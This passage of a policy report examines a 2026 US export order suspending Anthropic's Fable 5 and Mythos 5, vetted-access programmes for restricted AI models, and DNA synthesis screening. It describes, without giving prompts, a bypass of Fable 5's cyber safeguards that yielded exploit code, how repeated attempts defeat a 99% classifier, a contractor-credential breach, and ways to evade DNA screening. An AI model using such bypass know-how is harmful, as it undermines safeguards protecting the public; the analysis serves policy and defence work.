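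Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer within hours. Its older models stayed available.

The order named only the two new models. Some of the roughly 200 organizations that had the earlier Mythos Preview kept it, including Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the difference to the export rule rather than the organizations' merit. That seems right, since ENISA's job is to help defend European networks.

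On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. Selected institutions therefore regained access to the model with fewer safeguards first, while the public still had access to neither model.

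This second version of the controls was closer to the Select Agent Program, since the government approved institutions and did not distinguish among their staff by nationality. It was workable because the group was small and each institution could be expected to know who worked for it.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The change also covered deemed exports, according to his letter as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have access to Mythos 5, so the government kept some control over access without a licence requirement.

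### Weights, answers and access

The legal question was what Anthropic exports when someone abroad sends a model a question and gets a reply. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control.

| What Commerce might control | Whom it would affect | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
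| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if an answer is information someone needs to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because BIS has traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export |

In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce applied the requirement to the models themselves rather than to particular kinds of answers. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, but would have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

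Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the third reading is hard to defend. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS had also concluded, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website.

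Commerce could reply that a foreign company can use distillation to extract a model's abilities from its answers, as Anthropic itself has complained. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a competitor can automate distillation and can benefit without recovering the original weights.

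The stated grounds also fit the order poorly. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order barred Canadians and Japanese as well. Commerce also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, so if officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but not of the legal basis, and it depends on the government having a good way to settle the merits afterwards.

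No court decided whether the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, made that argument, among others, in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports that the case ended after Anthropic's customers abroad regained access.

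### The disputed bypass

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. A US company raised the matter with senior officials, according to public reports that Mayer Brown summarizes.

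David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

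Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, disputed both the danger and the process. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. By the end of the month, its tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

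If those test results are correct, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny them any capability that the bypass had shown. Anthropic ran the tests to defend its own product, but they are specific enough for a rival or a government laboratory to repeat.

The two sides may also have been judging different things. Anthropic measured what the Amazon researchers obtained, while officials may have worried that worse bypasses existed, which even a trivial result could suggest. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from Mythos 5's abilities, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic answered that testers had found no universal jailbreak. That is good evidence, but the company expects someone to find one eventually.

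Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work is also open to question. A demonstration of how to exploit a flaw is at least close to the working attacks that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, so Anthropic's argument that the demonstration was harmless depends mainly on other models being able to produce the same thing.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, recognized this as the central issue. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether only Anthropic's models had the worrying ability, whether unrestricted open-weight models had it too, and whether the department had tested all the models against the same standard. They also asked what would persuade him to lift the order.

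The political context makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had already stopped working with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. Selective enforcement doesn't prove the concern was insincere, but a published standard would have made it easier to judge whether it was.

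### Repairing the safeguard

Anthropic worked with the government on the classifier it introduced at the end of June, which it says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Even with a failure rate just under 1%, a person could get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would also leave a pattern in its logs.

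Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier recognizes the request but leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so Fable 5 could still find the flaws if a differently worded question got past the classifier. The fallback to Opus 4.8 is also odd, because Anthropic's own tests showed that model could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards blocked the request, the fix denied the user little, while honest programmers faced more interruptions.

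CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered them extraordinarily strong. If that assessment covered the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the order, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

Anthropic also committed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. Through the order, the government therefore got cooperation that it might otherwise have had to negotiate or legislate for.

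### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Software companies have long used common scores to rate the severity of flaws. No such score existed for jailbreaks, so Anthropic, Amazon and officials had no shared way to describe how serious a finding was. Anthropic began drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as severe as the one below.

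An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

The total determines the level. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is that the jailbreak adds nothing, it scores 0 overall, however widely it works.

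Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can fall even if no one fixes it, because other tools catch up.

The Amazon finding would score 0 if Anthropic's account is right, and much higher if Sacks was right about a cyber weapon. The scale shows where they disagree, but somebody still has to choose the tools to compare the model with and run the tests. Anthropic would have a conflict of interest in assessing its own models, and so would Amazon, which sells access to them.

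The scale also gives little weight to the chance that a known bypass points to others, a possibility that may have worried officials in June. Assessors could allow for this by using their power to raise the level.

Anthropic also opened a programme through which outside researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks privately. This is coordinated disclosure applied to a model's safeguards.

### Sorting people and recalling a model

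The order failed as a way of sorting people because it depended on citizenship, which Anthropic had no quick way to check. An internet address suggests where a user is, and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither shows citizenship. The order treated a French nurse in Ohio as a foreign national, but not an American on holiday in Rome. With more time, Anthropic could have asked users for documents, but it had only a Friday evening and, by its own estimate, hundreds of millions of users.

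Many users also reach a model through someone else's product. A company might have built Fable 5 into a sales tool used by its staff in several countries, or set its software to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically. National Law Review advised companies to trace these connections and identify which foreign employees could reach the models, even indirectly. Anthropic sees only the company's account, so even an accurate check of account holders would have missed these employees.

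A perfect nationality check would still have been a poor test of intent. If the maintainer of the dental clinics' booking system is Canadian and the thief is from Chicago, the order would have stopped the maintainer and let the thief through. Checking nationality makes more sense as a rough way to keep something from foreign governments, the main purpose of export controls, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or use a stolen account.

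The order worked as a recall. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide in one evening, without having to ask its customers for anything. In April 2005, by contrast, the World Health Organization asked several thousand laboratories in 18 countries to destroy samples of an old pandemic flu virus that they had received in routine test kits, and it took weeks to account for them all.

The recall was quick partly because Fable 5 was three days old, so few businesses depended on it, and because Anthropic is an American company that obeyed the order while publicly disagreeing with it. A US order would have had much less effect on a Chinese developer, and none on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

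A single case also can't show that the recall made anyone safer. Nobody has publicly identified an attack that it prevented, and GPT-5.5 and other capable models remained available throughout. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, argues that the recall hurt network defenders and angered Europeans. The first claim is plausible, since security teams lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though Anthropic had released it only days earlier.

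A government that uses a recall too freely may push people towards models that nobody can withdraw. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese AI laboratory, advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights to control their own fate. Both companies have products to sell, and their announcements don't show how many customers switched. But any customer who did switch would no longer be protected by the next safeguard that Anthropic repaired.

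### Rules and bills up to December

Commerce issued no general rule on access to AI models in the months after June. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on releasing leading models. Until then, he pointed to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't take part. The threat of another letter puts pressure on developers to use the voluntary scheme.

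In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips rather than models. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. This check is much more practical than the one Anthropic faced, because a data centre selling large amounts of computing power has far fewer customers than a chatbot, and most of them are companies.

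The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's unenforced control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The export regulations therefore contained less about AI models at the end of 2026 than in early 2025, even though the government had shown that it could shut off two models by letter.

Congress had not settled the matter either. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology covered by the export rules and so weaken the main legal objection to an order like June's. In mid-November *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Korea Times, 2026) reported that senators were considering other proposals. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill, covering chip sales, chipmaking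 equipment sales and chip tracking (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what form their work on AI would take.

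## Case reports: vetted access to restricted AI models since 2025

When the June export order sorted people by citizenship, AI companies already had programmes that sorted them by employer, stated purpose and identity, much as the Select Agent Program and NIH do.

OpenAI first offered vetted access in biology. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in that field, with safeguards that also hindered some legitimate researchers. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions can get a less restricted version of its services. They must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons.

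### GPT-Rosalind, one part at a time

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, only to approved organizations. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug makers Amgen and Moderna among the first customers but does not give the total number.

The list of controlled items is short because it contains versions of the model rather than dangerous subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. Research covers more advanced biology and includes the newest model. An organization with Discovery access needs another review to get Research access.

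Suppose a vaccine company in Belgium wants the model. It could not have applied in April, when OpenAI admitted only American enterprises, but OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organizations worldwide in September. An employee authorized to represent the company fills in the application and describes the research. *Request access*, the form OpenAI used during the preview, also requires a check of the applicant's government ID. OpenAI then judges whether the research is legitimate and has a clear public benefit, whether the company has a way to report misconduct and a named person accountable for safety, and whether it can keep unauthorized people out. If OpenAI approves, someone in charge at the company accepts the terms and the price, and an administrator switches the model on for particular employees.

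OpenAI approves each institution and lets it approve its own staff. Under the Select Agent Program, the government makes both decisions, and the FBI searches records on every scientist. Delegation suits a programme with many customers, and employers know their staff better than OpenAI can, but OpenAI has to trust them to vet carefully. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a similar programme for the company's general models, applicants tick boxes declaring that they have controls against disloyal insiders, including background checks "where appropriate". The published steps don't include a laboratory visit.

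OpenAI keeps control of the model's weights, so its rules on transfer apply to accounts. An approved organization may not share passwords with outsiders or build the model into a product for its own customers. Approval to use the model in ChatGPT doesn't cover the API.

GPT-Rosalind differs most from the public models in how its use is monitored. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published with a June update, the company doesn't run automated monitors that block this model's answers as it writes them. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on vetting the organizations it admits. The model is still meant to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. Classifiers and, in some cases, specialists check for signs of weapons work or use outside the approved purpose, and how much activity they can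 check depends on the customer's setup.

An approved employee with bad intentions would get most answers before anyone reviewed the requests. A scientist with a culture of plague could also misuse it before anyone checked, but inspections can be three years apart, while OpenAI could notice a suspicious series of questions much sooner.

OpenAI's possible responses include asking for more information and narrowing or revoking the customer's access. Under the terms for its general models, a customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline NIH sets for reporting a data leak. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

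### What approval unlocks

GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's newest biology model, gives an unusually clear measure of the difference that approving users makes, because it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. The two differ only in the limits on their answers and in who may use them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a Spanish-language account of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-6 was released on 30 October.

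On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6, which requires approval, refused 9.4%. Approval therefore unlocked about one question in five. GPT-Rosalind-6 also answered more questions correctly (78.3% against 63.3%). The two models have the same weights, so most of that gap probably comes from questions that Astra refused.

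The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8%. OpenAI has evidently become more cautious with approved customers as the underlying model has improved, and those customers' scientists may now get refusals they didn't get in June. OpenAI produced these figures using its own test, whose questions all concern the subject most likely to cause a refusal, so they don't show how often the model refuses a working biologist.

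Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. The pathogen rules have no equivalent, because the risk of wrong advice doesn't arise with a plague culture.

### Defenders against outbreaks

On 29 May OpenAI opened a programme for people who work to prevent epidemics. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two tracks. In one, OpenAI pays for outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind in tools such as early-warning systems. In the other, US and allied government bodies with approved health or biodefence missions get access.

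The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists five early partners: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the vaccine coalition CEPI, and Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, which screen DNA orders. Small companies, universities and non-profits from any country may apply. Applicants must describe their project and team, and answer questions about biosecurity and how they will control access. The model's limits stay the same for these users, but developers among them can use it for free.

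### Defenders of software

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) also uses a request to find flaws in code as its example of one a provider can't judge. In response, OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity through an automated check and organizations apply for their teams. Unlike the pathogen and genome rules, the programme doesn't require an institution, which suits a field where many capable people work alone. In April, OpenAI set out to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI releases.

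By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with one published flaw in a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw and suggests applying for access. For a verified defender, it writes the program and a test server to try it on, but refuses to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group doing specialized work, also writes the tools for running it against a live website. At the level meant for most defenders, the safeguards still block stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and breaking into other people's systems.

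Verified access would let the maintainer of the dental clinics' booking system get the demonstration she needs. It might do the same for the thief, who can also prove his identity. But his requests would be tied to his name, which should deter many thieves, and he would still have to attack the clinics without the model's help. The top level of access is harder to defend. In OpenAI's example, the user names a website to attack and supplies no evidence that its owner agreed, so the protection depends on the checks OpenAI made when it admitted the user. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at establishing what a user is targeting and whether the work is authorized.

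In August, OpenAI divided defenders' access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced work, including authorized attacks on systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports. The next month it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive its highest cybersecurity risk rating, critical. Only a small group of testers got the model's full cyber abilities, while other users got a version that refuses some cyber requests.

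GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, went first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasizes that the company trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request is risky, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Neither the pathogen rules nor the data rules have an equivalent, since a sample can't check whether its use is authorized. These check-ins are a promising way to verify authorization during the work, though their value depends on the model recognizing which requests are risky.

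### Partners by invitation

Anthropic admitted far fewer organizations to Project Glasswing than OpenAI did to its access tiers. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 40 organizations had access to Mythos Preview in April, slightly below Anthropic's own figure. The only restricted item was the model itself, and Anthropic chose partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco that could use it to repair widely used software. Such companies need little vetting because their identities and businesses are well known.

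Large partners can also do the most good quickly, because a repair to an operating system protects hundreds of millions of people. But inviting partners favours organizations the company already knows, which may not include a volunteer whose small program is used in thousands of products. A partner can also lose access through no fault of its own, as ENISA did under the June export order.

### What is old and what is new

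The table separates the elements that the AI programmes share with the select agent and data-access rules from those that depend on the model staying on its owner's computers.

| Part of a gate | Familiar from pathogens or data | New in the AI programmes |
|---|---|---|
| List | Tiers, with more scrutiny for the higher one | The controlled item can be the public model with looser limits |
| Decision | Approved institution, stated purpose, a signatory with authority | Automated identity checks for individuals without an institution |
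| Transfer | No sharing outside the approved group | Separate approval for each product that gives access to the model |
| Record | Reports of breaches within 24 hours | Monitoring of what approved users ask, between reports |
| Response | Suspension or loss of access | Narrower access for one customer, with nothing to collect |

The AI programmes publish less about their access decisions than the older regimes do. NIH names the researchers it approves, and the Select Agent Program reports its denials and appeals every year. OpenAI's system card and application pages explain how the company may refuse or revoke access but give no figures for how often it has. Nearly everything known about these programmes comes from the companies, including the number of defenders admitted and the good they have done, and news reports mostly repeat company announcements. Outsiders can therefore judge the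 access rules but not how strictly OpenAI or Anthropic applies them.

### A contractor's account

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that members of a private online chat group had used Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group got in using information leaked from Mercor, an AI start-up, and the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They did harmless things, such as building simple websites to test the model. Bloomberg's source said they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

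Under an older regime, this would be an insider breach, in which a person with real permission lets others past the controls. LLaMA's weights very probably leaked that way, and so did Mistral's. Even perfect vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have prevented this breach, because the group got in through Anthropic's own workforce. An AI company needs to apply its rules to its own employees and suppliers, as the Select Agent Program does to staff at laboratories that already have the agent.

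The consequences were much smaller than those of a stolen culture or a leaked file. Anthropic could cut off the group's access to the model, and the group had no weights to copy, though it would have kept any answers it had already received. Anthropic, which was still investigating, said it had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's working environment or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems.

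The company could end the access only after somebody noticed it. Classifiers that look for dangerous requests would not have flagged a few simple websites, so a provider also has to watch for signs of unauthorized access, such as an account in use from two cities at once. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to log in by a method that resists phishing, in which a fake page or message tricks someone into giving up a password. This protects approved users' accounts from strangers, but a user can still log in for friends.

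### Who is left out

An organization needs an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI to use GPT-Rosalind, and the separate route for academic laboratories is open only to universities in the United States. A retired virologist or a biologist between jobs has no obvious way to get access. OpenAI could reply that neither would get Ebola from the Select Agent Program, and that a person without an institution has nobody to supervise the work. That argument is stronger for growing a pathogen than for analysing published genomes on a laptop.

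OpenAI has addressed the complaint about cost more fully. Its academic plan gives an approved laboratory up to 30 free places for up to 12 months, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). The plan doesn't include the API, so a laboratory can't connect its own software to the model. When the free period ends, the laboratory may have to pay or stop using the model.

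Scientists outside the United States have gained the most from changes since April. A laboratory in Nairobi can now apply for access through a paid agreement, or for free access through Rosalind Biodefense, but it still can't use the free academic plan available to a laboratory in Ohio. The difference matters in an outbreak. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that CEPI was using GPT-Rosalind to speed up work on a vaccine for a strain of Ebola then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Scientists in those countries can benefit from such work, but they can't choose what to ask the model unless their own institutions are admitted.

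Some security researchers complain that even after they are admitted, the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model (The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch). Hugging Face had the same trouble with Claude during its own break-in. The complaint is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, since blocking defenders from those tasks protects nobody. It is weaker for the newest abilities, where a few months' delay gives people time to repair their software.

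OpenAI has itself argued for wide access. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it reported that its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which would make broad access a net gain for defenders. The company also says it is using a significant amount of computing power to repair open-source software for free. A maintainer who receives a good repair may not need access to the model, but she then depends on OpenAI to choose her program.

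Some critics would rather tighten access than widen it. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted at the launch of GPT-Rosalind that researchers were warning that models trained on biological data could help people design dangerous pathogens. When OpenAI admits a university or start-up to satisfy critics who want wider access, it also adds accounts that an insider could misuse, which worries the critics who want tighter access.

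### Companies as judges

Another objection is that developers decide who gets access. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* calls it a concerning trend that companies now keep their most capable models for customers they approve. Buntz observed in May that OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access to GPT-Rosalind, a little over a week after President Trump had postponed an order on reviewing powerful models before release. The voluntary scheme that Trump signed a few days later lets developers choose their customers.

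The companies that vet applicants for restricted AI models know those models better than any official does. They also had programmes running within months, whereas the Select Agent Program can take years to process a single application. But a company also hopes to sell subscriptions to the applicants it judges, so it has a reason to approve a large drug maker quickly and to spend little time on a small laboratory that will never pay much. Serious misuse would be very bad for the company, which gives it a reason to vet both carefully.

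The standards leave a lot of room for these motives. The FBI search checks only for legal bars, whereas OpenAI asks whether research is "legitimate" and has a "clear public benefit", criteria on which reasonable people disagree. A cosmetics company studying skin irritants might pass or fail depending on the reviewer. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* explains that the company receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on those it rejects, though applicants may submit a revised proposal.

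An organization that OpenAI refuses can still apply to Anthropic, which decides separately. A dishonest applicant could do the same, and would need only one company to make a mistake. A shared list of refused applicants would prevent this, but one company's error could then shut an honest scientist out everywhere, so the list would need an independent appeals process.

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a Caribbean newspaper, describes it as an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share includes computing, model credits and technical help. OpenAI will provide trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense, Anthropic will provide its own, and Google DeepMind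 aims to do the same.

The lab could become a more accountable judge, because it will work with the national health, animal health and defence science agencies and will have a scientific advisory committee. The announcement covers its funding and mission but doesn't set rules for which scientists may use the models, what they must prove or how they would lose access. The companies also still supply the models, and if OpenAI applies its usual terms, it could turn down a user the lab had approved.

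## Discrete things around the model that can still be gated

A scientist who gets advice from an AI model, restricted or open-weight, still has to buy materials before she can act on it. A company that makes DNA to order sells a physical product to a named customer, so it can list dangerous sequences, ask who wants them and record what it ships. Researchers and governments have also proposed or adopted controls on new pathogen datasets, AI tools that do one kind of biological work, and chips for training large models, all of which are easier to define than a chatbot's abilities.

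### Ordering DNA

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four chemical units, which biologists write as letters. They can send a supplier a sequence as text and receive the DNA by post. Rules on moving pathogen samples between laboratories do less good if someone can order the parts instead. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first precautions to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2006 journalists from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA sent to a home address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests this may have pushed governments and companies to act.

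Suppliers acted first, when several of them formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to check sequences and customers, keep records and report worrying orders to the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The supplier's software compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff then review the customer and decide whether to fill, delay or reject the order. Carter and Butchello report that for an ordinary order, the customer usually needs only a link to an institution. When a sequence resembles part of a pathogen, suppliers often ask for documents about the institution and a signature from its biosafety officer.

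Suppose a veterinary laboratory in Denver orders a short stretch of DNA from a listed animal virus to check that a diagnostic test works. The supplier's software finds the match, and the laboratory's biosafety officer signs for the order. A man who places the same order from his flat has no biosafety officer to sign for it. The two customers sent identical text, as did the thief and the maintainer of the dental clinics' booking system. But the supplier can tell its customers apart, because few people have any use for that sequence, and nearly all of them work somewhere with a biosafety officer.

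### What tests of the screening have found

The screening software is good at recognizing known sequences. In an October 2025 study in *Science* by Microsoft and the biosecurity organization IBBIS, it missed some proteins that AI tools had redesigned to look unfamiliar. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the tests took place entirely on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, much as a software vendor does under coordinated disclosure. Microsoft and IBBIS also put some of the study's data and tools behind tiered access, because the material could help someone probe the screening.

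A second weakness is that checking each piece of DNA separately can miss a dangerous sequence that a customer has split among several short pieces. The manager used the same weakness to work out a salary from two permitted totals. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel wrote a program that considers the whole order and estimates how hard it would be to assemble the pieces into a known toxin. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a Vietnamese news report, says the program caught every disguised order in the test set with no false alarms.

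That is impressive because short pieces of DNA from dangerous organisms also occur in harmless genes, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. But the researchers built the test set themselves, and the program looks for toxins that are already known. It also needs the whole order, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, warns that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none has all the pieces.

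### American rules from November 2026

The US government's 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal money for life sciences research, but it left many decisions to suppliers. They could choose their own software, for example (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

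A new U.S. policy requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, so an exact match is almost never a coincidence, though harmless relatives of a pathogen can share its DNA. Verified screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

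The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This gives the seller some of the control that a company has over a model it serves. Machines already in laboratories are more like open-weight models. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back these machines or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it.

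An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch what their staff buy.

The policy doesn't cover a privately funded company or a person paying with a credit card. Agencies should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds nothing in it to bring that about. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, includes other doubts. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but isn't sure NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it new.

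Bills in the Senate and the House would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in 2027. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that others operate. Leaders of American DNA makers also signed, although they would bear the cost. The makers that already screen have been competing with firms that don't.

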